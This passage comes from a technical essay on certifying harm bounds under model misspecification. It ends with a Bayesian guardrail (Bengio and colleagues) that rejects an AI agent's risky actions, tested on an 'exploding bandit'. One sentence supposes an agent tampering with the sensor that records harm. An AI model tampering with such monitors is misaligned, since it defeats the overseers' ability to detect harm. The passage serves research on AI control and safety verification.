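If the adversary must use the same θ₁ and θ₂ everywhere, the exact calculation is intractable in general. The researchers therefore enlarge the set until the calculation is manageable, which keeps the bound sound, though it may be looser. They recommend finding the lowest and highest value of each transition probability that θ₁ and θ₂ allow, then treating each pair as an ordinary interval. The table shows the ranges that the two methods gave, at 99.9% confidence, for the policy that was actually best.

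| Benchmark | Quantity | Separate intervals | With shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 5,463 states | Probability of success | 0.670 to 0.814 | 0.719 to 0.767 |
| Mars rover, 191,868 states | Probability of success | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Mars rover, 1,749,083 states | Probability of success | 0 to 0.877 | 0.599 to 0.635 |
| Betting game, 93,825 states | Expected reward | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 |

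For the smaller rover model, the calculation took 115 seconds instead of 92.

Independence between components can also narrow a bound. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025), partly funded by ARIA, studies systems made of several parts. A network of ten computers, each working or broken, has 1,024 possible states. But if a computer's chance of breaking depends only on its own state and its neighbours', the verifier can learn about each computer separately and needs far less data.

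It is difficult to combine the parts without loosening the bound again. Suppose one part fails with a probability p between 0.2 and 0.6 and another, independently, with a probability q between 0.1 and 0.3. Multiplying the limits gives an interval of 0.02 to 0.18 for the probability that both fail and 0.28 to 0.72 for the probability that neither fails. If the probability that both fail is 0.18, then p must be 0.6 and q must be 0.3, so the probability that neither fails is 0.28. The two intervals would also allow 0.18 for both failing together with 0.44 for neither failing, a combination that no choice of p and q can produce.

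Schnitzer and colleagues exclude many of these combinations with extra inequalities. For example, p − 0.2 and q − 0.1 can't be negative, so their product can't be either, which gives pq ≥ 0.1p + 0.2q − 0.02. In seven benchmarks, multiplying the limits gave worst-case values that were off by 8 to 36%, while the inequalities gave the exact values to the precision reported. In an aircraft benchmark, a method that didn't use independent parts needed a million recorded runs to reach its guarantee. Multiplying the limits matched that guarantee with 100,000 runs, and the inequalities matched it with 60,000.

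These are large gains, but all the tests used benchmark models in which the assumed structure was true by construction. The targets were also much less demanding than a typical harm bound. A range of 0.488 to 0.515 is narrow for a probability of success, but certifying a risk of one in a million requires a range thousands of times narrower.

The added structure also makes the set smaller, so the real process is more likely to lie outside it. A verifier who wrongly assumes that the tunnel's pumps fail independently will report 0.02% when the true figure may be close to 1%. Added structure therefore only partly answers the objection about width, because tightening a bound this way is safe only when the dependencies are known, and a bound that rests on assumed ones may be false.

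Some other methods get tighter results by not covering the worst case. *Probability-Raising Causality for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes with PAC Guarantees* (Oura and Ito, 2025) presents a method for finding states that make an undesired outcome more likely. The method assumes that the unknown parameters follow a probability distribution, and it tests models sampled from that distribution. By the formula it uses, a property that holds in all of 1,000 sampled models holds, with 95% confidence, for at least 99.7% of the distribution. But the real system has only one set of parameter values, which may be in the other 0.3% or outside the distribution altogether.

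### Structural errors outside the intervals

Even wide intervals allow for errors only in the probabilities of transitions the model contains. If a state is missing, the adversary can't send the system there. A model of the tunnel that has states for working, leaking and flooded pumps but none for a fire gives fire zero probability.

The model may also lack memory that the real system has. In a Markov decision process, the current state is supposed to contain everything about the past that matters for the future. Suppose a machine overheats, so that its probability of harm is 1% in each of the first five steps and 10% in every later step, but the model has a single "running" state. Engineers who always stop their tests after five steps will estimate a probability of about 1% per step, however many tests they run. With the interval [0.01, 0.03], which contains that value, the bound for a ten-step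 mission is 26.3%, but the real probability of harm is 43.8%. An interval that reached up to 10% would have given a valid bound of 65%, because the adversary can imitate any memory effect that stays within the interval. But the engineers had no reason, from their tests, to make the interval that wide.

A third error is to fix a transition's probability at zero. Suppose harm occurs if and only if a closed valve opens by itself, and a modeller assumes it never does. The interval for that transition is then [0, 0], so the adversary can't use the transition and the bound on harm is zero. If the valve actually opens with probability 1 in 1,000 at each step, the probability of harm over a mission of 1,000 steps is 63%.

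Data can sometimes expose a wrong structure. In the rover example, θ₂ had to be between 0.3 and 0.6. If messages that depend only on θ₂ are found to get through between 75% and 85% of the time, no pair of reliabilities fits all the intervals. Schnitzer and colleagues show that when the structure is correct and the overall confidence is 99.9%, such a contradiction has a probability of at most 0.1%, so they treat it as evidence against the model. The verifier can then go back to separate intervals, but any interval that pools counts from transitions assumed to be identical still depends on that assumption. Finding no contradiction is much weaker evidence that the structure is correct, because there may be too little data, or the data may come from situations where the error makes no difference.

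### Intervals that include zero

It is safer to give an unobserved transition a probability interval from zero to a positive upper limit. The adversary can then give the transition a positive probability or set it to zero. Robust value iteration works as before for the probability of reaching harm.

Whether the interval includes zero matters for requirements about what a system keeps doing forever. Suppose a robot must return to its charger repeatedly, and each attempt to dock succeeds with a probability in [0, 0.5]. The adversary can choose zero every time, so the guaranteed probability of meeting the requirement is 0. If the lower limit is one in a million instead, a robot that keeps trying will eventually dock each time, so the guaranteed probability is 1.

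Bahmani and colleagues call a model *stable* if every transition either has a positive lower limit or is impossible. They prove that the standard methods for ordinary Markov decision processes extend to stable models, while other models require methods designed for games against an opponent. The usual shortcut is to maximise the probability of reaching a state from which success is certain. In one of their unstable examples, the controller can guarantee a two-thirds probability of success, but the shortcut gives a strategy that succeeds only one third of the time.

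Researchers often avoid the problem by assuming they know which transitions are possible and raising each zero lower limit to a tiny positive number. This doesn't change the harm bound for transitions into harm, because the adversary already uses the upper limit. But for a transition into safety, such as a repair, it can make the bound far too optimistic. The adversary can no longer prevent the repair forever, so in a model with no other way out of the unrepaired state, the repair is certain to happen eventually.

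Bahmani and colleagues point out that models learned by a reinforcement-learning system are naturally stable, because every transition in the data gets a positive probability. But a stable model of this kind must give a probability of exactly zero to every transition missing from the data, and a rare harmful transition is especially likely to be missing. The formula for harmless runs would instead put a small positive upper limit on that transition's probability.

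## How much must a bound widen if the simulator is off by a stated amount?

A verifier can allow for an error that all the simulators share by using the credal set of every distribution within a stated distance, or *radius*, of one simulator's distribution. Researchers call this approach *distributionally robust optimization*. How far the harm bound rises depends on how the verifier measures distance.

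### Total variation and relative entropy

The *total variation* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If it is at most e, and the simulator gives harm a probability of p, then by definition

real probability of harm ≤ p + e.

The real probability reaches this limit if a share e of all outcomes, harmless in the simulator, are harmful in reality.

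Frigg and colleagues used *relative entropy* for the fish pond, but with the model and reality swapped. Here it is the average, over real outcomes, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of real to simulated probability. It measures how strongly those outcomes would count as evidence against the simulator. If it is 0.01 per mission, it takes about 300 missions for the evidence to favour the real distribution over the simulator by 20 to 1, since ln 20 is about 3.

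Suppose that the relative entropy is at most h. Merging all outcomes into just "harm" and "no harm" can't increase it, so the real probability of harm q must satisfy

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ h.

The harm bound is the larger of the two values of q at which the left side equals h. No smaller bound would be valid, because multiplying the probability of every harmful outcome by q/p and that of every harmless one by (1 − q)/(1 − p) gives a distribution at exactly distance h.

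With p at one in a million and h at 0.01, the bound is about 0.0016, or one in 640.

| Simulated probability p | Bound with total variation 0.01 | Bound with relative entropy 0.01 | Relative-entropy bound divided by p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.145 | 1.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.027 | 2.7 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.0038 | 38 |
| 0.000001 | 0.010001 | 0.0016 | 1,570 |

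Under both measures, the bound widens most in proportion for rare harms. Total variation adds the same amount to every probability, so an allowance of 0.01 raises a probability of one half only to 0.51 but makes a one-in-a-million risk about 10,000 times larger. Raising the probability of a rare harm from p to q requires a relative entropy of roughly q ln(q/p) − q. Because q is small and the ratio q/p enters only through its logarithm, a distribution can make a rare harm a thousand times more likely and still stay close to the simulator's.

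With h at 0.01, the verifier could certify that the real risk is at most one in a million only if the simulated risk were around one in a million divided by e^10,000. If the simulated risk is one in two million, the verifier can certify the same limit only by showing that h is below about 0.0000002.

Relative entropy also can't account for an outcome that the simulator wrongly gives zero probability. The ratio is then infinite, so no set of finite radius contains the real distribution. If the simulator cannot produce harm, the bound stays at zero however large h is. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review of the field, calls it "popping" when a scenario has zero probability in the original model but positive probability in the worst case. Unlike total variation, relative entropy doesn't allow popping, so it is a poor choice for a verifier who fears that the simulator leaves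 out a hazard.

### Limiting the error in the tails

Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, compared distances between probability distributions by calculating how low the simulated risk must be to guarantee a real risk of at most 1%. They took 25 normal distributions with means from −1 to 1 and standard deviations from 1 to 2, such as an engineer might get by repeatedly resampling data. For each distance, they chose the central distribution that could cover all 25 with the smallest radius. They found that the simulated risk had to be zero with total variation or relative entropy, and at most 0.03% with χ², a distance based on squared differences.

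A limit on the likelihood ratio gave a much tighter bound, 0.49%. Under such a limit, no event is more than M times as likely in reality as in the simulator, so the harm bound is M × p. Here M was 2.05, so a simulated risk of one in a million would become about two in a million. The limit controls relative error, which is usually what matters for rare events, as Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis point out in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence* (2013). But the central distribution had to have a standard deviation of 2.03, larger than that of any of the 25, so the method needs a simulator built to exaggerate extremes.

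A fixed limit on the ratio is a lot to assume. Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, call it untenable in many cases, since it forces the real probabilities of extreme events to shrink at least as fast as the simulated ones. *Rényi divergences* offer something in between. Let w be the ratio of an outcome's real probability to its simulated probability, and let M_α be the average of w^α over the simulator's outcomes, for some α above 1. The Rényi divergence of order α is a rescaled logarithm of M_α. After rearrangement, the inequality that Atar and colleagues prove is

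q ≤ p^((α−1)/α) × (M_α)^(1/α).

At high α, the first factor is close to p, so the bound is again roughly proportional to p. The verifier can compute the bound for every α for which M_α is known and use the lowest.

Suppose a simulator gives flood height a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and harm means a flood at least 4.75 metres above the simulated average. The simulator gives this a probability of one in a million. If the real average is 14 centimetres higher, the relative entropy is 0.01, and the earlier bound, which uses only that figure, is 1,570 in a million. The real probability is 2.0 in a million, and the best Rényi bound, at an α of about 37, is 2.1 in a million.

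The bound is less tight if the simulator gets the spread wrong. If the simulator gets the average right but the real standard deviation is 1.1 metres, the relative entropy is again about 0.01. The real probability is 7.8 in a million, and the best Rényi bound is about 15 in a million. The ratio w grows so fast at extreme heights that M_α is infinite for any α above 5.8.

These bounds require much more knowledge than a relative-entropy bound. Birrell and colleagues explain that the verifier has to control all the moments of the logarithm of w, not just its average. At high α, outcomes that almost never occur dominate M_α. If a hidden fault raised the probability of harm from one in a million to one in 640, M_37 would exceed 10^100. A verifier who puts a modest limit on M_37 has therefore assumed that no such fault exists, and data can rarely support that assumption. In Birrell and colleagues'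 example, which uses the failure times of 124 lithium-ion batteries, very few batteries failed unusually early or late.

### Wasserstein distance

Neither total variation nor relative entropy accounts for how far apart two outcomes are. If a simulator predicts a flood of exactly 3.00 metres and the real one is exactly 3.01 metres, the total variation is 1, its maximum, and the relative entropy is infinite. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, give a practical example. Insurers' reserves move in jumps, but analysts often approximate them with Brownian motion, a continuous random path that makes calculations easier. The relative entropy between the two can be infinite even when they look almost the same.

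The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance by which one must move the outcomes of one distribution to turn it into the other. For the two floods it is 1 centimetre. Suppose the distance is at most e, and pair each simulated outcome with the real outcome it moves to. If the real outcome is harmful, either the simulated one was already within some distance r of harm, or it moved by more than r. Since the average move is at most e, at most a share e/r of the outcomes can move by more than r. Therefore

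real probability of harm ≤ (simulated probability of coming within r of harm) + e/r.

This holds for every r, so the verifier can pick the one that gives the lowest total.

For example, if simulated floods have an average height of 3 metres and a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, the simulated probability of overtopping a 5-metre wall is about 3 in 10 million. If the Wasserstein distance is at most 1 centimetre and r is 80 centimetres, the bound is 0.14% + 1.25%, or about 1.4%. Blanchet and Murthy derive the exact worst case, which moves the outcomes nearest to harm until the average shift across all outcomes reaches the Wasserstein limit. In this example, it raises every flood between 3.92 and 5 metres to the top of the wall, which gives a bound of 1.1%.

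The bound is so high because the simulator could be off by nearly a metre in one flood out of a hundred and still have an average error of 1 centimetre. If the verifier knew that the error never exceeds 1 centimetre, the bound would be the simulated probability of a flood above 4.99 metres, which is still only about 3 in 10 million. For rare harms, a limit on the largest error gives a much tighter bound than a limit on the average error.

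### How one-step errors accumulate

So far the distance has applied to a whole mission, but engineers usually compare a simulator with reality one step at a time. Suppose that in every state, and for every action the system may take there, the total variation between the simulated and real distributions of the next state is at most e. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track how much the two distributions overlap. To find the overlap, one takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each state and adds these up. They prove that at least a share 1 − e of the overlap survives each step, so after n steps the total variation is at most

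1 − (1 − e)^n.

The bound covers harm at any time during the mission if each state also records whether harm has already occurred. An error of 0.0001 per step can add 0.095 to the probability of harm over 1,000 steps and 0.63 over 10,000. The older calculation, which adds up the errors, gives 0.1 and 1. To keep the allowance for a 1,000-step mission below one in a million, the error per step, e, would have to be below one in a billion.

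This also gives a precise meaning to the formula (1 − ε)^n in "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", with ε as the largest total variation distance between the simulated and real transitions in any one step. A small constant error in the equations no longer forces ε to be 1, provided the simulator's transitions are random enough to overlap with the real ones.

A better proof can't reduce the allowance, because Lobel and Parr have shown that their bound is the tightest possible. Their proof uses a pair of systems similar to a real machine that breaks down with probability 0.0001 at each step and stays broken, and a simulated machine that never breaks. After 1,000 steps, the probability that the real machine has broken down is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5%. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from how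 developers train the simulator.

The relative entropies of the individual steps add up. An average of 0.00001 per step gives 0.01 over 1,000 steps, which is enough to raise a bound of one in a million to one in 640.

When the dynamics are deterministic, total variation is useless for the reason the two floods show, and the verifier needs a limit on distances instead. Let the simulator's rule be wrong by at most d in one step, and suppose that it never moves two states more than K times as far apart as they were. K is the rule's *Lipschitz constant*, or stretching factor. If the simulated and real states differ by E_n after n steps, the simulator's rule stretches that difference to at most K × E_n, and the error in the rule adds at most d:

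E_{n+1} ≤ K × E_n + d.

With d = 0.005 and K = 4, the values for the fish pond, the error is at most 0.005 after one step, 0.025 after two, 0.105 after three and 0.425 after four. After five steps the limit is 1.705, but the states range only from 0 to 1, so the limit is no longer informative. Making the rule four times as accurate delays this by only one step. If K is below 1, the error never exceeds d/(1 − K), however long the mission lasts.

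*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) extends this reasoning to random transitions by replacing the difference between two states with the Wasserstein distance. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that once the radius reaches the greatest distance between any two states, the set includes the distributions that put all their probability on a single outcome. One of these outcomes is harmful, so the bound is 100%.

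*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes limiting K when training simulators so that errors compound less. This helps only if the real system doesn't stretch differences much either. If the real dynamics quadruple a small gap between two states and the simulator can at most double it, the simulator's prediction from at least one of those states must be off by at least the size of the original gap.

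### The tightest bound that stated facts permit

A verifier can also describe what it knows as a list of facts about the system instead of a radius. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues, 2010) introduced a method that finds the highest and lowest probability of failure among all scenarios consistent with those facts. Each scenario combines a rule that turns inputs into outcomes with a probability distribution for the inputs. The upper limit can't justifiably be set any lower, because some scenario that fits all the facts would exceed it.

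Suppose a quantity lies between 0 and 1 and has an average of 0.1. The probability that it is at least 0.5 is highest when it takes only the values 0 and 0.5. An average of 0.1 then requires a probability of 0.2 at 0.5, so the tightest upper bound is 20%. Owhadi and colleagues prove that the worst case often puts all the probability on a few points like this, so a computer can search for it.

In their main example, a gun at the California Institute of Technology fires a steel ball 1.8 millimetres wide at a steel plate. Failure means the ball doesn't go through. The plate is between 1.5 and 2.7 millimetres thick, and the ball travels at between 2.1 and 2.8 kilometres per second and strikes at up to 30 degrees from head-on. These three inputs vary independently, and the average area of the hole is between 5.5 and 7.5 square millimetres. A formula fitted to 56 experiments gives the area of the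 hole for each combination of inputs.

| What the verifier uses in addition | Upper bound on failure |
|---|---|
| Limits on how much each input can change the area, with a standard inequality | 66.4% |
| The same limits, with the tightest possible bound | 43.7% |
| The formula for the area | 37.9% |
| The formula, and a median speed of 2.45 km/s | 30.0% |
| The formula, and an angle that is always 30 degrees | 28.0% |
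| The formula, and uniform distributions for all inputs | 3.8% |

A verifier who assumed uniform distributions would report 3.8%, about a tenth of what the known facts justify. Owhadi and colleagues stress that the facts permit a system that fails 37.9% of the time, so the difference doesn't come from a loose method. In that system, 37.9% of the plates have the greatest thickness and every ball arrives head-on at 2.289 kilometres per second, just too slow to pierce them. This worst case suggests measuring the plates' thickness next, because learning more about it should lower the bound, while reducing the maximum angle would not.

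If the permitted probability of failure were 5%, the verifier could not decide whether the system is safe, because the uniform distributions and the worst case both fit the facts, but only the uniform distributions meet the requirement. In such cases, the method can show whether an experiment would help. For instance, with a permitted probability of 30%, every unsafe scenario has at most 59.9% of shots in the upper half of the speed range. An experiment that found a larger share would prove the system safe, as long as the other facts are right.

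The example only partly accounts for structural error. Owhadi and colleagues calculated the 37.9% figure as if the fitted formula were exact. They didn't use the formula directly for the 43.7% figure, but they calculated the limits on each input's effect from it, so a wrong formula could make those limits wrong too. To fix this, they suggest using the model to calculate how much an input can change the model's output, using experiments to put an upper limit on how much it can change the model's error, and adding the two. They also warn that the stated facts may be wrong, for example because someone has applied a physical law outside its range of validity.

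### Where the radius comes from

A verifier can calculate a radius statistically when the data come from the real system. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) gives the standard formula. If the verifier sorts n independent observations into m categories, the radius for relative entropy is a chi-squared quantile with m − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by 2n. For ten categories and 95% confidence, the radius is about 16.9/(2n), so roughly 850 observations give a radius of 0.01.

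This set is centred on the observed frequencies, not the simulator's distribution. If the observations are simulator runs, the set closes in on the simulator's probabilities, as learned intervals do. The formula is also an approximation that breaks down for outcomes too rare to appear in the data. If none of the 850 real observations is harmful, the bound is zero at any radius, because relative entropy excludes every distribution that gives positive probability to an outcome that was never observed. The formula for harmless runs gives a limit of about 0.35%.

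Total variation avoids this fault, but its radius is at least as hard to establish as the harm bound. To show that e is at most one in a million, the verifier must show, among other things, that the real probability of harm is at most one in a million above the simulated one. With tests alone, this takes about three million real missions without harm, and by then the verifier has little need for the simulator. A radius for single steps is easier to estimate because each mission supplies many steps, but it has to be far smaller.

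The radius can also come from a more accurate model. Blanchet and Murthy assume that a car insurer has enough claims data to build a detailed model of its reserves. One can then run the detailed model alongside the simpler one, Brownian motion, paired so that they stay close together, and use the average gap as the radius. This gives a valid limit on the simpler model's error relative to the detailed one, but it doesn't account for the detailed model's own error.

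Without data or a better model, the radius is an assumption. Birrell and colleagues call the set "a modeling choice" and treat each choice as a stress test. A verifier can instead report how large the error could be without making the claim of acceptable risk false. If the simulated risk is one in a million and the acceptable risk is one in 10,000, the claim holds as long as the relative entropy is below about 0.00036 per mission. Reporting this threshold is honest and useful, but an error of that size would take about 8,000 missions to detect at odds of 20 to 1, so few verifiers could confirm that the real error is smaller.

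### Untested conditions

A radius based on plenty of real data still applies only to the conditions the data cover. For example, after one second of falling, the skydiver model without air resistance gives a speed of about 9.8 metres per second and the real speed is about 9.7, so a verifier with a record of only the first second would find an error of 0.1. That radius would be far too small after 20 seconds, when the model gives 196 metres per second, the real speed is 55, and the error is 141.

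More data from the first second would not help, because one can always describe two real systems that behave identically in the tested conditions and differently outside them. The test record is equally probable under both, so no statistical method can use it to tell them apart, and a radius that covers one may not cover the other.

The same problem arises when a simulator's users change the system's policy. In the proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, the total error is a sum of one-step errors over the states that the real system visits under a particular policy. A new policy may reach states that the old one did not. If an old controller never drove on ice, its records give no information about the simulator's error on ice, however many miles they cover.

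To extend a radius beyond the tested conditions, a verifier has to assume something about how fast the error can change. If the verifier assumed that the skydiver model's error kept growing at its average rate over the first second of the fall, the estimated error after 20 seconds would be 2 metres per second, about a seventieth of the real error. A physicist who knew that air resistance grows with speed could make a better estimate, but would also know that the model is missing a term.

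## Can Bayesian updating over many theories give a sound bound?

A verifier with several rival theories of a system can use data to weight them. Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's weight before the data (its *prior* weight) by the probability of the data under that theory, then rescales the results to add up to one. The new weights are the *posterior*. As wrong theories lose weight, a harm bound based on the posterior can tighten, whereas a worst-case bound over a fixed set of theories cannot.

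Bayesian updating over many theories works well under *realizability*, the assumption that the true process is among those theories. The assumption is false if every theory has a structural error.

### Confidence in the least wrong theory

Suppose a verifier has two theories about a delivery drone. One gives each flight a 0.1% chance of harm and the other 1%, and they start with equal weight. The real chance is 3%. After 100 flights, three of them harmful, the odds in favour of the 1% theory are

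(0.01³ × 0.99⁹⁷) / (0.001³ × 0.999⁹⁷) ≈ 416 to 1.

The standard deviation of the harm rate across the weighted theories has dropped from 0.45 to 0.04 percentage points, but the estimate is still two percentage points too low. More flights move the estimate closer to 1%, not towards the true rate of 3%.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a general version of this. When the truth is outside the model, the posterior concentrates near the theories with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. In this example, that relative entropy is about 0.013 per flight for the 1% theory and 0.073 for the other. The result needs some technical conditions, and Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples where the usual condition on the prior is not enough. Jewson (2026),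 in the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains that the influence of a badly chosen prior fades as data accumulate, but more data generally does not reduce the effect of a wrong model.

If two theories are equally wrong, the posterior may still strongly favour one of them, as *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) points out. Suppose a coin is fair, but one theory gives heads a probability of 60% and the other 40%. After 10,000 tosses, a typical surplus of 100 heads or tails gives odds of about 10¹⁷ to 1 for one of the theories. If the tosses continue, the favoured theory will keep changing forever.

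Bayes' rule only compares the theories with one another. To find out whether even the best one is wrong, the verifier has to compare that theory's predictions with the data. Under the drone's 1% theory, three or more harmful flights in a hundred happen about 8% of the time, so the check shows no clear problem when the odds reach 416 to 1. After 1,000 flights with 30 harmful ones, the check is decisive, because a record that bad has a probability of about 2 in 10 million under the 1% theory.

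The check fails when harm is rare. If all three rates were 10,000 times lower, the theories would give harm rates of one in 10 million and one in a million, and the real rate would be three in a million. There would then be a 97% chance of seeing no harm in 10,000 flights. In that case both theories fit the data, so their weights barely change, and the average harm rate is less than a fifth of the real one. The verifier would need about 10 million flights to see 30 harmful ones.

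Ordinary data can also lead to a theory that is wrong about extremes. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) gives the example of a bell curve. With enough data, the posterior settles on the curve with the correct mean and standard deviation. Under that curve, an outcome at least six standard deviations from the mean has a probability of about 2 in a billion. Under other distributions with the same mean and standard deviation, the probability can be as high as 1 in 36, about 14 million times as much.

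They admit that a moderate amount of data would expose a distribution that extreme, but a milder error is harder to detect. Suppose measurements follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, except that one in 10,000 comes from a curve five times as wide. The probability of a measurement more than 6 from the mean is then about 2.3 in 100,000, over 10,000 times the probability under a model that leaves out the wider curve. Yet about 90% of samples of 1,000 measurements would contain none from the wider curve.

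### What the usual repairs change

A wrong model also makes the stated uncertainty unreliable. According to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), a Bayesian interval's coverage can then be arbitrarily far from its nominal level.

A common repair is *tempering*, which raises the probability of the data to a power below 1 so that the weights change more slowly. With a power of 0.1, the drone's first 100 flights give odds of only 1.8 to 1 for the 1% theory. But after 1,000 flights with the same share of harm, the odds are again 416 to 1. Tempering delays false confidence, but it can't give weight to a harm rate that no theory contains.

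Jewson also describes methods that replace the standard score for fit with one that is less sensitive to outliers. These methods can describe typical cases better, but they are risky for a harm bound because the outliers may be the only evidence of danger in the data.

### The cautious theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for a bound on the probability of harm that a guardrail could compute before each of an AI system's actions, rejecting the action if the bound exceeded a threshold. They argue that averaging the probability of harm over all the theories guarantees no such bound, because the other theories can outweigh the true one. If the guardrail instead used the highest probability that any theory gives, a single far-fetched theory could block every action.

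Their compromise for independent data is to use the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. They call it the cautious theory. For example:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1% | 0.0006 |
| B | 0.3 | 5% | 0.015 |
| C | 0.1 | 10% | 0.010 |

The cautious theory is B, so the bound is 5%, compared with an average of about 2.6%.

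The guarantee applies once the true theory has the highest weight. Write w* and h* for the true theory's weight and probability of harm, and w and h for the cautious theory's. Then w* is at least w, and wh is at least w*h* because the cautious theory has the highest product. Together these give

w*h ≥ wh ≥ w*h*,

and dividing by w* gives h ≥ h*. The real probability of harm is therefore at most the cautious theory's.

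If the data are independent, the list of distinct theories is countable and the true theory has positive prior weight, the true theory eventually gets the largest posterior weight and keeps it. But the theorem doesn't specify when. If C is the true theory in the example, the 5% bound is half the real risk, and the verifier cannot tell from the weights that C has yet to overtake the other theories.

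Bayesian updating may take a long time to favour the true theory when theories differ only about rare harm. Suppose the true theory gives harm a probability of two in a million, its rival gives one in a million, and they agree about everything else. The relative entropy between them is about 0.0000004 per observation, so it takes nearly 8 million observations for the evidence to favour the true theory by 20 to 1.

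### A set of plausible theories

An AI system's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it observes next. For dependent data, Bengio and colleagues use a result that holds from the first observation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight.

The proof tracks 1/w*, the inverse of that weight. If the true theory assigns observation z probability t(z), and the weighted average of all the theories assigns it m(z), then updating on z multiplies 1/w* by m(z)/t(z). Since z occurs with probability t(z), the average of this factor is the sum of m(z) over the observations that can occur, which is at most 1. So 1/w* never rises on average. The probability that a positive quantity with this property ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ, just as a gambler at fair odds has at most a 5%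 chance of ever multiplying their money by 20.

The verifier ranks the theories by posterior weight and chooses a cutoff. A theory's share is its weight divided by the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it, and the theory counts as plausible if its share is at least the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.2, A and B in the table are plausible, but C is not because its share is 0.1. The harm bound is the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory, which is 5% here. With a cutoff of 0.05, C would also be plausible and the bound would be 10%.

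If the cutoff is below δ times the true theory's prior weight, the set contains the true theory at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, the cutoff must be below

0.05 × 1/1,024 ≈ 0.00005.

A theory with a posterior weight of one in 20,000 can still set the bound. Before any data arrive, all 1,024 theories are plausible, and the bound is the highest probability of harm under any of them.

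A 5% chance of losing the true theory is too high for a verifier who wants to certify a risk of one in a million. Setting δ to one in a million lowers the cutoff to about one in a billion. This only roughly doubles the evidence needed to exclude a wrong theory, because that evidence grows logarithmically as the cutoff falls. For the same reason, a list of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely theories requires only about seven times as much evidence as a list of 1,024. Computation is a bigger obstacle. Bengio and colleagues say that finding the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior, which is itself unsolved for realistic theories.

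The set of plausible theories can help when the record of harm is in doubt. Suppose one theory predicts whether harm occurs and another predicts whether a sensor records it. While the sensor works, both assign the same probabilities to the observations, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. If the cutoff is low enough, both remain plausible with high probability, and the guardrail could reject an action that either theory predicts would be harmful, including tampering with the sensor.

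### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these bounds on a gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list specifies which features increase the reward. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible lists. An arm's reward varies around the number of its features that are on the list, with a standard deviation of 1. The agent sees the features but has to learn the list from its rewards.

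The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold, set at roughly the average payout of the best arm. The most profitable arms are therefore also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm. The experimenters ran 10,000 episodes and compared four guardrails, which differ in the probability of harm that they check against a chosen limit:

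| Guardrail | Probability of harm that it checks |
|---|---|
| Cautious theory | The one under the theory with the highest product of weight and harm |
| Plausible set | The highest one under any plausible theory |
| Posterior average | The weighted average over all theories |
| Cheating | The true one, which a real verifier does not know |

The cheating guardrail allowed almost no explosions when the limit was low. It allowed many at a limit of 10% per step, as expected, because 25 steps at 10% each give a 93% chance of an explosion. The posterior average also prevented explosions when the limit was low, but at higher limits the machine exploded often, and the agent generally earned less than with the cheating guardrail.

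The plausible set's performance depended heavily on the cutoff. With a cutoff near 0, it rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a cutoff near 1, it rejected few arms and there were many explosions. In between, it performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with more reward and fewer explosions and sometimes the reverse. The cautious theory was about as conservative as a plausible set with a low cutoff, even though its theorem requires independent data and these data were not independent.

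With 1,024 equally likely theories, the guarantee is empty for any cutoff above about 0.001. At high cutoffs in the experiments, the plausible set overestimated risk across all arms more often than the theory required, but it usually underestimated the risk of arms whose true risk was 50%. A guardrail can therefore have a good average record while failing on the most dangerous actions.

The test also favors the posterior average, because the experimenters drew the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior. This makes the average correct across many episodes by construction. The experimenters did not test any of the guardrails on a reward rule missing from the 1,024 theories.

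### Why the nearest theory is not enough

Every bound in the paper requires the true theory to have a positive prior weight. If the list of theories omits the true one, its prior weight is zero, so no positive cutoff can be below δ times that weight.

Bengio and colleagues remark that a modified form of their convergence result still holds if one replaces the true theory with the theories closest to it in relative entropy. The posterior weight then concentrates on those theories. But the harm bound no longer applies to the real probability of harm. With the nearest theory in place of the truth, the proof above shows only that the cautious theory gives harm at least as high a probability as the nearest theory does. In the drone example, the nearest theory gives 1% and the bound settles at 1%, but the drone does harm in 3% of flights.

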